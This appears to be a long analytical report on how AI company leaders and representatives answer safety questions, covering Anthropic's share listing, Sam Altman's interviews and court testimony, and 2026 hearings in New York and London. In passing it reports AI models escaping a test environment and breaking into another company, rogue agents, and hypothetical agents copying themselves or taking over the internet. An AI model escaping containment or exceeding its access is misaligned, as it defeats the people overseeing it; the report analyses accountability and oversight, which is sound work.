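| Speed | The industry should slow down (Amodei, 2026) | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |
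| AI that builds AI | It could outrun people's ability to control it (Amodei, 2026) | It could outrun safeguards, but is also a "virtuous cycle" that may give Anthropic an advantage |

Anthropic's leaders and its lawyers describe much the same dangers. The warning about testing is blunter than Leike's answer, although he was speaking about one model more than a year earlier. The clearest tension is over speed. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's essay. This did not break a promise, because his plan allowed models to keep improving. But someone who read only the essay might not have realised that Anthropic considered frequent releases essential to its business.

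In the prospectus, Anthropic also plainly answers the question reporters had asked Leike. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described its release decisions as judgement calls and said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that the company might be unable to put adequate safety measures in place if its models developed too quickly.

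Anthropic was less open about its safety spending. Wang and Soni report that it did not disclose the amount and called the returns unclear. Earlier in September, it had said that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That figure is specific, but covers only one week and leaves out salaries.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) gives the text. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company had undercut its own safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

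At least 80 prominent people had signed when The National reported on it, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want faster AI development. Some had ties to a competitor, though this doesn't affect whether the charges are true. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising it in 2025.

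Anthropic's own documents support much of the first charge. Mint reports that by September Claude accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions, and METR had found that development was speeding up. The second charge is fair if "undercut" includes openly withdrawing a promise. The third is disputed. The Center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, but Amodei had written in October that the company played a key role in passing California's law, SB 53, and had argued for a stronger version. Records of what Anthropic asked legislators to change could settle the dispute.

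Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, went further and said that Anthropic's leaders warn of self-improving AI in public but "in private" boast to investors that it is their competitive advantage. The warning and the boast do contrast, but by then the company had made both in a public filing.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its fullest answer to these charges had come a month earlier, in Amodei's reply to Calvin, who had made several of the same criticisms. Amodei agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He also listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business:

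- It had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, after it had built stronger safeguards against hacking.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate work, and competitors use this to win customers.
- It stopped selling to companies controlled from China, including those operating through other countries.

This reply is substantive because it gives dates and policies that customers and competitors could contradict. thezvi welcomed it but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

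Amodei disputed the premise of the charge that Anthropic is racing. He argued that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier, which would make being ahead part of the safety plan. The remaining question is how anyone could tell whether Anthropic raises standards more than it speeds up the race. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023. But in 2026 it cited competition as its main reason for giving up the commitment to pause, so at least in that case, the race had more effect on Anthropic's standards than they had on the race.

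### Are the warnings advertising?

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that sceptics see warnings that AI might end the world as part of a push to make AI companies' products "seem all-powerful". Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the companies, with elections and share sales approaching, were seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

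Some critics object to what the warnings leave out. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, has long thought that Anthropic focuses too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots. She called its reputation a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

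The best reply to the claim that these warnings are only advertising comes from people who had little to gain from the publicity. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect employees to be more relaxed in private than their leaders are in public, but Coxon and Marks describe the opposite. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and worried about what might come after them, a distinction that would make poor advertising.

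Their evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. This does not refute Shoker's argument, because even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other harms and help to sell shares.

Amodei suggested a useful way to divide the claims when he responded to the accusation of "safety theater" in November 2025. He said that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Apollo's advice against deployment and the eleven-month gap in the filters can be verified now. Both are specific and embarrassing, and would do little to help sell Anthropic's products. His forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet depends on the future. It may be an honest estimate, but it also makes the technology sound immensely powerful, and because he said only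 that this could happen, a year without such a takeover would not prove him wrong.

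## Sam Altman in interviews: questions about trust

Interviewers often ask Sam Altman why anyone should trust him with such a powerful technology. No document can show that a person will act well in the future, the way a system card can show that a company ran a particular test. Altman has answered the question several times, once under oath, and how much he said often depended on the follow-up question.

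### Five exchanges at TED, April 2025

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Altman on stage at TED's Vancouver conference on 11 April 2025. *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (Nuñez, 2025) called it the year's most uncomfortable and important AI interview. The fullest transcript is Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*.

Anderson asked whether anything Altman had seen inside OpenAI had scared him. Altman spoke of "moments of awe" and said the company was "not secretly sitting on a conscious model" or one that could improve itself. He then listed dangers he expected from future models, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control. This reply is partial because he denied two rumours without saying whether anything had frightened him. Anderson then asked more narrowly whether OpenAI checked for such dangers before a release. "Of course, yeah," Altman said, citing the company's Preparedness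 Framework. That reply is explicit, and outsiders can compare it with the framework and the system cards.

The next exchange went worse. Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why. Altman said he didn't know the exact number (a claim of ignorance), said there were "clearly different views" about safety (a general reply), and pointed to the company's track record (a deflection). Anderson objected that the track record wasn't the issue. "No, it kind of is," Altman replied. Anderson said that what mattered was whether "the pieces are in place to shut things down quickly". Altman agreed that this was important, then explained that OpenAI learns by releasing models while the stakes are fairly low. He did not say whether OpenAI could shut down a dangerous system. Anderson had also followed Altman's change of subject, and never returned to the departures.

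Anderson did better when he asked how OpenAI could release agents with guardrails that stopped them from going too far. Altman first deflected the question from public safety to personal preference, saying that people could choose not to use an agent and phone the restaurant themselves. Anderson pointed out that somebody else might tell an agent to "rewrite the internet". Altman then called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced", but he still didn't describe any guardrails.

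Anderson next imagined an agent that decided to copy itself everywhere, and asked whether OpenAI had drawn red lines. Altman said that the Preparedness Framework was for this. The reply is implicit, since it amounts to "yes" but a viewer would have to read the framework to find the lines. Altman added that he could tell Anderson was "not a big AI fan", and Anderson then defended himself instead of asking what the red lines were. The question deserved a fuller answer, given that fifteen months later OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company.

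For the exchange on accountability, Anderson had prompted one of OpenAI's own models for the most penetrating question he could ask Altman. It produced a question about who had granted Altman the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species, and "how are you personally accountable if you're wrong?" Altman said that Anderson had been asking versions of this for half an hour, and added, "What do you think?" The best label for this reply is dodging, because Altman neither answered the question nor openly refused to.

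Anderson then asked about Altman's core values. Altman called himself "a nuanced character", admitted making mistakes and said it would be "hard to give us a bad grade" on putting safe, capable AI in people's hands. This question was easier than the previous one because it was about character rather than consequences. Anderson didn't ask again who could hold Altman to account.

Altman answered part of that question five months later, when Tucker Carlson asked what moral framework governed ChatGPT. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said (Fortune, 2025). He clearly said who was accountable, but didn't say what anyone could do to him if he got it wrong.

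Near the end of the TED interview, Anderson asked whether AI companies could collectively agree to slow down. Altman deflected by saying that they often delayed things individually, and added that most of them communicated with each other, "with one exception". Anderson asked who the exception was, and Altman replied, "I'm not going to say." The follow-up led him to refuse openly instead of only hinting. Anderson also asked whether Altman would attend a small summit on safety limits and urge his colleagues to come. Altman said "Of course", then added that he cared more about what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted, without mentioning his colleagues.

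Some of these labels depend on which transcript a critic reads. The Singju Post omits "Of course" from the answer about the summit, so Altman seems to change the subject without answering. It also attributes "but no answer" to Anderson during the exchange on accountability, which makes the words sound like a complaint. In Coconote's transcript, Altman says them because Anderson hasn't answered the question Altman put back to him. Anyone accusing Altman of evasion should check the wording against the video.

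### "Why should people trust you?"

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, and Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed Altman about it. According to the transcript of Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, Allen said Altman was predicting that AI would transform every aspect of people's lives, and asked why the public should trust him to lead that change.

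Altman began, "First of all, not literally every," and spoke at some length about how people would still care most about other people. In Bull's typology, this reply takes the question too literally. Altman then said it was very important that the people building AI were trustworthy, and that almost everyone in the industry felt the gravity of the work. He didn't think the public should "have to trust a single person to get every decision right". He said OpenAI believed in giving people the tool and letting society decide what rules to put around it.

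The Daily Caller News Foundation complained in *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer* that Altman spent most of his reply on what AI would not change and never directly said why people should trust him personally. Both points are accurate, and only about two-fifths of his words concerned trust. The article quotes almost the whole reply, including some sentences missing from the automatic transcript, so its readers could judge for themselves.

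However, the article gives Altman too little credit for disputing the question. "You shouldn't have to trust one person" is a reasonable response to "Why should we trust you?" But it doesn't explain who can overrule Altman when he is wrong. "Society" is too vague an answer, because he named no law, regulator or board with that power. The part of his reply about trust is best labelled general.

Tucker Carlson co-founded the Daily Caller News Foundation, which calls itself nonpartisan. Its article ends by mentioning OpenAI's "alleged wokeness and left-wing leadership", which has no bearing on whether Altman answered. The Western Journal, another conservative site, ran the same article as *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*, so the two headlines count as one judgement.

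Axios also had a financial interest. It disclosed that a licensing and technology deal with OpenAI was helping to pay for its expansion into several cities (Axios, 2026). In its column that morning, Axios warned that Altman had "every reason to hype the technology" but did not report the exchange about trust.

Allen asked no follow-up about trust. Later in the interview, when Altman mentioned a Republican who was open to OpenAI's ideas, Allen asked twice who it was. He could have been as persistent about trust by asking, "If you make a bad decision, who can stop you?"

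Allen interviewed Altman again in early September, this time with his colleague Maria Curi, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, Altman asked the public to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon. People could check that claim once they had Astra, but they had no comparable way to check his prediction that progress on alignment and safety would determine the company's pace from then on.

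Altman also said the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he told Allen that this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* comments, "Neither claim is false, and OpenAI needs both of them believed." That fairly summarizes why listeners can find Altman hard to read even when he doesn't contradict himself.

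### Why an assurance counts for little

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in mid-September, Altman said, "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing." According to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, his reasons were that it was the right thing and that the companies felt the magnitude of what they were doing. These reasons don't help a listener judge his intentions, because an executive who didn't intend to do the right thing would give them too.

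Hearing a leader say "trust us" should barely change a listener's mind if untrustworthy leaders are almost as likely to say it as trustworthy ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If 99 percent of trustworthy leaders and 97 percent of untrustworthy ones would say "trust us", hearing it raises the chance that this leader is trustworthy from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97)). Letting outside investigators read internal records and publish what they find would be stronger evidence. If 60 percent of trustworthy leaders would do that, but only 20 percent of untrustworthy ones, the chance rises to 75 percent (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)).

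Questioning Altman under oath doesn't help much either. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Altman testified in May 2026. Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman said he would "just amend" his answer to yes.

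Molo's follow-up got Altman to replace a hedged reply with an explicit one, but the jury learned nothing more about his honesty. Perjury law is little use here, because it would be hard to prove that Altman doesn't believe he is trustworthy. The first reply may have been more honest, since hardly anyone is *completely* trustworthy. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is taking a lot of punches on the witness stand* (2026) is scathing about Altman, but it uses this exchange as an example of Molo's pettiness.

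### A question of fact

Lawyers in the same case asked a much better question about Altman's honesty. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass its internal safety board. When the lawyers in the case asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no".

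Murati may be mistaken, and she now runs a competing company, but the lawyers' emails or testimony could show whether they cleared the model. A reporter could ask Altman a similar question, such as "Has any OpenAI model bypassed the safety board, and who approved it?" Listeners would learn more even from a refusal to answer than from another assurance that he is honest.

One false statement would not prove that someone is generally dishonest, so a fair judgement needs several examples. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the board dismissed Altman in 2023 over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports her testimony and Altman's rejection of the descriptions of him as dishonest. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit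 later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict does not show whether Murati's account is right.

### What could count as evidence

At TED, Altman pointed to OpenAI's track record. That is a sensible place to start, but Anderson was right that a good record with weak models is weak evidence about much stronger ones. Altman has since come close to agreeing. In a Fortune interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he recalled his reaction to the Hugging Face breach as "Okay, we're in a different league now."

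Admissions that hurt the speaker are more believable than assurances. In the same interview, Altman said "We have not solved alignment", which could worry both customers and investors. The admission hurt him less than it might have because he added that no other lab had solved it either.

OpenAI's response to attempts to limit its power is also evidence. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, by Casey Newton, compares Altman's praise for democratic control of AI with OpenAI's lobbying. The company lobbied against a California safety bill, SB 1047, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability when people use its models to cause serious harm, as long as it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but readers can check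 the bills themselves. The Illinois bill is directly relevant to Anderson's question about accountability because it would limit when courts could hold OpenAI liable.

In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he was chief executive again within days. Whether or not the board was right, people have reason to ask who could remove him now.

Altman has proposed better evidence than his own word. In September he wrote on X that every frontier lab had a responsibility to show that it could develop powerful systems safely, and he suggested independent auditors. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before some of its most important training runs. This answers the trust question better than anything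 he told Allen. But OpenAI writes the safety cases itself, so they will do little for public trust unless outsiders can examine them.

At Dreamforce he also compared AI companies with the aviation industry, which learns from each accident. But in the United States, a federal agency investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings, so passengers don't have to rely on an airline's account of its own crash.

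### When "I don't know" is an answer

At the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and he said he didn't know. This is a clear non-reply, as was his statement at TED that he didn't know how many people had left his safety team. But the TED question was about his own company, and a colleague could have looked up the number. He had no such way to find out how Anthropic handles its unreleased models.

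Altman also explained why he lacked information. According to IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*, he said that each company knew its own safety standards but could not see enough of what its competitors were doing. TheWrap quotes him as calling this a race "in the fog of war". He said that shared standards and more openness between companies would help. His admission is informative because he explained why the information was missing and what would help supply it.

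Altman could still have said what he thought of Anthropic's August risk report, or of METR's criticisms, without vouching for the company.

His answer was convenient too, because Anthropic's shares were due to start trading the next day. A "yes" would have helped a competitor sell shares, and a "no" would have looked like an attempt to spoil the sale. Bavelas thought this kind of conflict made people equivocate. But his uncertainty is credible, because METR had doubts about Anthropic's methods even after seeing material the public had not seen.

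### How journalists see him

Journalists disagree about what makes Altman difficult to interview. Defector's *An Evening With Sam Altman And Steve Kerr* describes a public conversation in San Francisco in late 2025 where Altman stammered or sat silent for about ten seconds at a time. The writer thought he "rarely answered questions directly, even when they were simple", and called his response on wealth inequality a non-answer.

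The writer plainly dislikes OpenAI, and some of his or her complaints are about Altman's delivery. Rogers and Norton found that audiences rate halting speakers lower even when they answer the question. When someone asked Altman whether OpenAI might bring some bad into the world, he said, "I don't think this will be an only good story." The writer translates this as "yes", so the answer is an implicit reply rather than an evasion.

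Newton has almost the opposite complaint, that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side". Newton was discussing a blog post, which Altman had time to polish, so both descriptions may be accurate. Newton also says Altman and other chief executives were honest when they warned that AI would bring new risks. Fortune (2026) was harsher. After The New Yorker investigated Altman's honesty that April, Fortune wrote that it was hard to finish the article believing that people could trust him.

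Others have been kinder. Axios called the first September conversation a "measured interview", and Katie Couric Media titled its piece on his April 2026 conversation with the journalist Laurie Segall *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview*. Anderson, who had pressed Altman harder than most, told him on stage that he conducted himself impressively, but that some people wondered, "is that the real you"? Altman said he would take the feedback, then asked for an example of something he had done that showed power had corrupted him. Anderson cited OpenAI's move towards becoming a for-profit company, but said he didn't think money was Altman's motive. He then asked what having so much power felt like, and Altman replied, "Shockingly, the same as before."

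## Company representatives questioned by lawmakers, October 2026

An interviewer who gets a vague answer from Altman can do little more than ask again. Lawmakers can order a company to attend, put its representative under oath and ask its competitors the same question. In October 2026, lawmakers in New York and London held hearings eight days apart with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The New York lawmakers used an oath and the threat of subpoenas (legal orders to appear), while those in London invited the companies to attend.

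### Who came to New York

The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022, with ten AI bills to consider, according to *At NYC’s AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control* (Stan, 2026). One proposal was for a city-run "kill switch" that could shut AI systems down.

The company representatives testified under oath. Meta had agreed in late September to attend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the New York City Council threatened to subpoena them, council speaker Julie Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, received a subpoena but did not attend. It replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city, and the city is now taking legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI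 oversight hearing*.

The companies chose whom to send, and none sent its chief executive, although Altman had testified at the Senate hearing in May 2023. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the four witnesses. Logan Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models. The other three work on policy: Morgan Dwyer at OpenAI, Alice Friend at Google and Shane Cahill at Meta. A policy official may honestly not know who approved a test or why a colleague lost a job, so the choice of witnesses limited what the council could find out.

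Three former researchers also testified, and two of them gave rough odds of disaster. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

### "I don't know"

Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". The Associated Press gives the fullest version of Dwyer's answer, in a report carried by the Texas broadcaster KSAT. Dwyer made four points:

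1. She did not know.
2. She did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent.
3. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable."
4. "We" should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.

Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Kevin Dugan of The Wall Street Journal ends the quotation after the third point. Stan opens by saying that company staff "could not put a number on the worst-case risk", which is true but omits everything after the first point. Repeating only the first two points would make OpenAI sound indifferent to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, when Dwyer said the opposite in the next sentence.

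Dwyer's answer gets the same clarity label in the Journal's version and the AP's. Menin wanted a number and Dwyer openly said she didn't have one, so her answer is a claim of ignorance in both. She also disputes the question and gives her reason in both versions.

In the Journal's version, Dwyer condemns catastrophic risk, as any company's representative would, and says nothing about what OpenAI will do about it. The AP's version also includes a condition for training a model. The condition is fairly weak, because Dwyer said what "we" should do, not what OpenAI will do, and OpenAI would presumably judge the strength of its own case. But a lawmaker could ask to see that case, since OpenAI now writes safety cases before some training runs. The Journal's owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but the Journal's cut, if anything, made OpenAI look worse.

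Even the words that both reports quote differ slightly. The AP quotes Dwyer on the chance that something catastrophic "will go wrong", while the Journal has "will work", which is probably a mishearing. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* has a full transcript of the ten-hour hearing, links to the video, and advises checking the video before quoting.

Menin heard the whole answer, so she wasn't reacting to a shortened quotation. She had some reason to object to the claim that the percentage doesn't matter. Chances of 1 and 20 percent may both be unacceptable, but a chance of one in a billion might be acceptable. Dwyer's own condition, a strong case that a model will stay under control, also depends on some kind of estimate, because making that case means claiming that the chance of losing control is very small.

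In Dwyer's defence, Menin had asked about AI in general, which includes other companies' models and models not yet built. OpenAI could have a strong case for each of its own models without knowing the total risk. Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had such a case for the model it was training at the time. The answer would have either given the council a case to inspect or shown that OpenAI was ignoring Dwyer's condition.

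Instead, according to the AP, Menin rebuked Dwyer. Dwyer's second answer was worse than her first. She repeated that the percentage didn't matter, and said that "the commitment to safety" did and that OpenAI had it. She no longer mentioned human control. This reply is a deflection, and no evidence could show it to be false.

### The other three companies

ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reports how the others responded to the question about measuring risk. The Paraguayan newspaper translated their answers into Spanish, so these labels are based on what each answer meant, not its exact wording.

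| Representative | Answer in summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, Anthropic | Anthropic has worked on measuring risks for four years and publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are | General |
| Friend, Google | Science does not yet offer a rigorous basis for giving precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks | Claims ignorance |
| Cahill, Meta | Meta has several layers of safeguards, and he did not want to be imprecise | Declining to answer |

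Graham's answer is the most useful of the three because people can read the reports. But in its August report, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "low" and gave no probability. Graham could also have cited the probabilities that his colleagues Amodei and Hubinger had given in public. Those were personal estimates, and he may not have felt free to adopt them for the company, but he could have told the council whether Anthropic had its own view.

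Friend gave the best reason for not answering. But Menin had not asked for a precise number, so Friend could have offered a wide range, as Turner in effect did. Cahill raised a similar worry about imprecision but explained it less.

Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk, and called this "troubling at best". She was right that none had given a number. That doesn't make all four answers evasive, because Dwyer, Friend and Cahill let the audience know they weren't giving one.

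### A promise with a trigger

ABC Color reports that Menin also asked the companies to promise, under oath, not to release a model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. This was much harder to answer vaguely because it specified both a trigger and a consequence.

Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said outside evaluators and the American and British governments helped test its models, and that OpenAI had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary.

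This general reply is more evasive than "I don't know". Menin asked whether OpenAI would always delay a release after a failed test, which an outsider could observe. Dwyer instead made the delay depend on OpenAI's own opinion of its model, without saying that she was rejecting Menin's condition. The past delays are some evidence, particularly as OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra only a week earlier, but they show only that OpenAI sometimes waits.

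OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse. Companies run hundreds of tests, and a model can fail a minor one and still be safe to release. An outsider the company did not choose might also set a test that no model could pass. Dwyer could have said this and named the tests that OpenAI would treat as decisive.

The companies had been just as general in their written statements, which they had time to prepare. Meta told the council that "safety is core to everything we do". OpenAI wrote in its letter that it tested models for dangerous capabilities, strengthened security and monitored its safeguards for failures. CBS News quotes no test results from either company.

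In the headline of *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (Edwards, 2026), the news site Hell Gate accused the executives of bringing up diseases to evade the council's safety questions. Talking about diseases that AI might help cure would be a deflection in reply to a safety question, but not in an opening statement, before anyone has asked anything. The charge of evasion fits Dwyer's reply about failed tests better than her reply about probabilities.

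### Questions drawn from the news

Menin based one question on an interview Politico had published the day before, in which Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Menin asked the companies why the public should accept that trade-off.

According to Dugan, the companies replied that safety protocols were important and that risks of catastrophe were not acceptable. They were answering an easier question than the one they were asked. Altman had been talking about harms such as misuse, scams and hacks, and he could think those worth accepting while agreeing that a catastrophe was not. Dwyer came closer to answering when she said that "clearly some risks are unacceptable" but that OpenAI thought it important to get the technology to as many people as possible so they could benefit.

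That is a partial reply, because it gives a reason for the trade-off. It leaves out which harms OpenAI expects the public to tolerate, and why scam victims should accept their losses because other people find AI useful. Dwyer's answers are consistent with each other and with Altman's remark if "bad things" excludes catastrophes. She could have said so in one sentence, and that would have been the best available defence of Altman.

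Lawmakers also asked Dwyer about a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that month that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether this was why they were fired. She added, "What I do know is that OpenAI has strong internal policies" against retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

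The first part is a believable claim of ignorance, since heads of policy don't usually decide whom to dismiss. The second part is a deflection, because a policy against retaliation doesn't show that the company followed it in this case, or that it covers employees who take their concerns outside the company. Altman, who was in a better position to know, declined to comment when Politico asked him about three departed researchers.

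Being under oath made it riskier for Dwyer to lie about the dismissals, but she still could not tell lawmakers what she didn't know. Questions about events inside a company need a witness who took part in them. OpenAI could have sent someone who knew the answer, or Dwyer could have offered to answer in writing by a set date.

### Legal liability

Menin also asked who would be legally liable when an AI model caused serious financial harm or death. Ya Libnan lists this among the questions where a lack of direct responses frustrated her. It then quotes Friend, who supported a comprehensive federal framework for AI and said Google had long held that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI".

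If that was Friend's answer on liability, it was a general one. The principle is sensible, and it would stop a fraudster from using the excuse that a chatbot wrote the emails. But it covers what is illegal, and Menin wanted to know who pays. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the principle does not establish whether the developer, the people who set up the test or nobody is responsible.

A company facing lawsuits can still state a general position without admitting fault in any case. For example, it can say whether developers should pay when an agent causes harm that its user did not ask for.

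### The Commons committee

On 13 October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the same four companies, three weeks after writing to them. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed some likely questions in advance, including whether testing before release should be a legal requirement. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* adds that the committee asked for written answers before the session.

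The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first heard evidence from former employees of AI companies, then immediately questioned the companies about it. The timetable in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) allowed one hour for all four companies, or about fifteen minutes each. The companies' witnesses again came mainly from policy departments.

The answers contrasted most sharply when MPs asked about binding rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

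| Representative | Answer in summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic | Rules should be mandatory, because voluntary commitments are not enough | Explicit |
| Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI | Some rules should be mandatory, starting with the reporting of incidents | Explicit |
| Owen Larter, Google DeepMind | The company's priority is to work on standards | Deflection |
| Rob Sherman, Meta | The UK is not starting from a blank page, because it already has regulators for particular sectors | Implicit |

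Larter clearly deflected, because Infobae reports that he was asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework. Standards can be voluntary or compulsory, so his answer fits either position. Sherman's reply suggests that Meta sees little need for a new law, though he didn't say so directly.

Duff Gordon's answer is narrower than Booth-Smith's but more specific, because he named a rule that OpenAI would accept. It also matches Dwyer's statement to the New York council that voluntary commitments were not enough and that OpenAI supported regulation of frontier models. A company gives up little by agreeing to rules that no one has written yet. A better test will be whether OpenAI and Anthropic support a particular bill that would restrict them.

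Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that the session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to show that nobody could rely on voluntary self-regulation. That aim gave him a reason to choose questions that would divide the witnesses. But Google and Meta could still have said "no" and explained why, as Jensen Huang did when he opposed new laws in September.

Some of the other answers were more specific than anything reported from the companies in New York. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic's most immediate risk was in hacking, where its Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, and that AI could do real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons. According to LBC, he also said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe." The word "deployed" excludes models still in testing, and the summer's break-ins had happened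 during tests.

### Whether a company could withdraw a dangerous model

MPs also asked what the companies would do if the British security services or the UK's AI Security Institute told them a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports the replies in Polish. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw the model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and, if it controlled the model, could stop training or deploying it.

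Booth-Smith's answer has more substance because he said what Anthropic would do, while Duff Gordon mainly said what OpenAI could do. Booth-Smith's promise is still weak in one respect, because Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing. But if an agency published a warning and Anthropic kept selling the model, everyone would at least know that Anthropic had something to explain.

Both representatives admitted that they might not be able to switch off a model that another company hosts. The admission is informative and rather awkward for them. It also matters for New York's proposed kill switch, which might need to work on computers the developer does not run.

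Sherman and Larter had faced much the same question in November 2023, when Larter worked for Microsoft. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that the chair of a House of Lords committee asked whether their companies could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. Sherman largely deflected, saying that it depended on the technology and how people used it, then talking about preparing before a release and about Meta's guide to responsible use. Larter did not respond, though the magazine notes that the session was short of time.

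Meta would have found it harder than most companies to answer honestly, because it cannot get back every copy of an open model such as Llama once people have downloaded it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of their models as services that they can interrupt, so the plainer answers of 2026 may partly reflect an easier position.

Public officials gave the most explicit replies of the day. Henry de Zoete, who directs the AI Security Institute, told the committee that the institute did not certify models and could not stop companies from releasing ones it considered dangerous. When MPs asked Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that for now it was. When Menin asked Dwyer for a promise about failed tests, Dwyer had cited work with the British government, but de Zoete made it clear that testing by his institute does not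 amount to approval.

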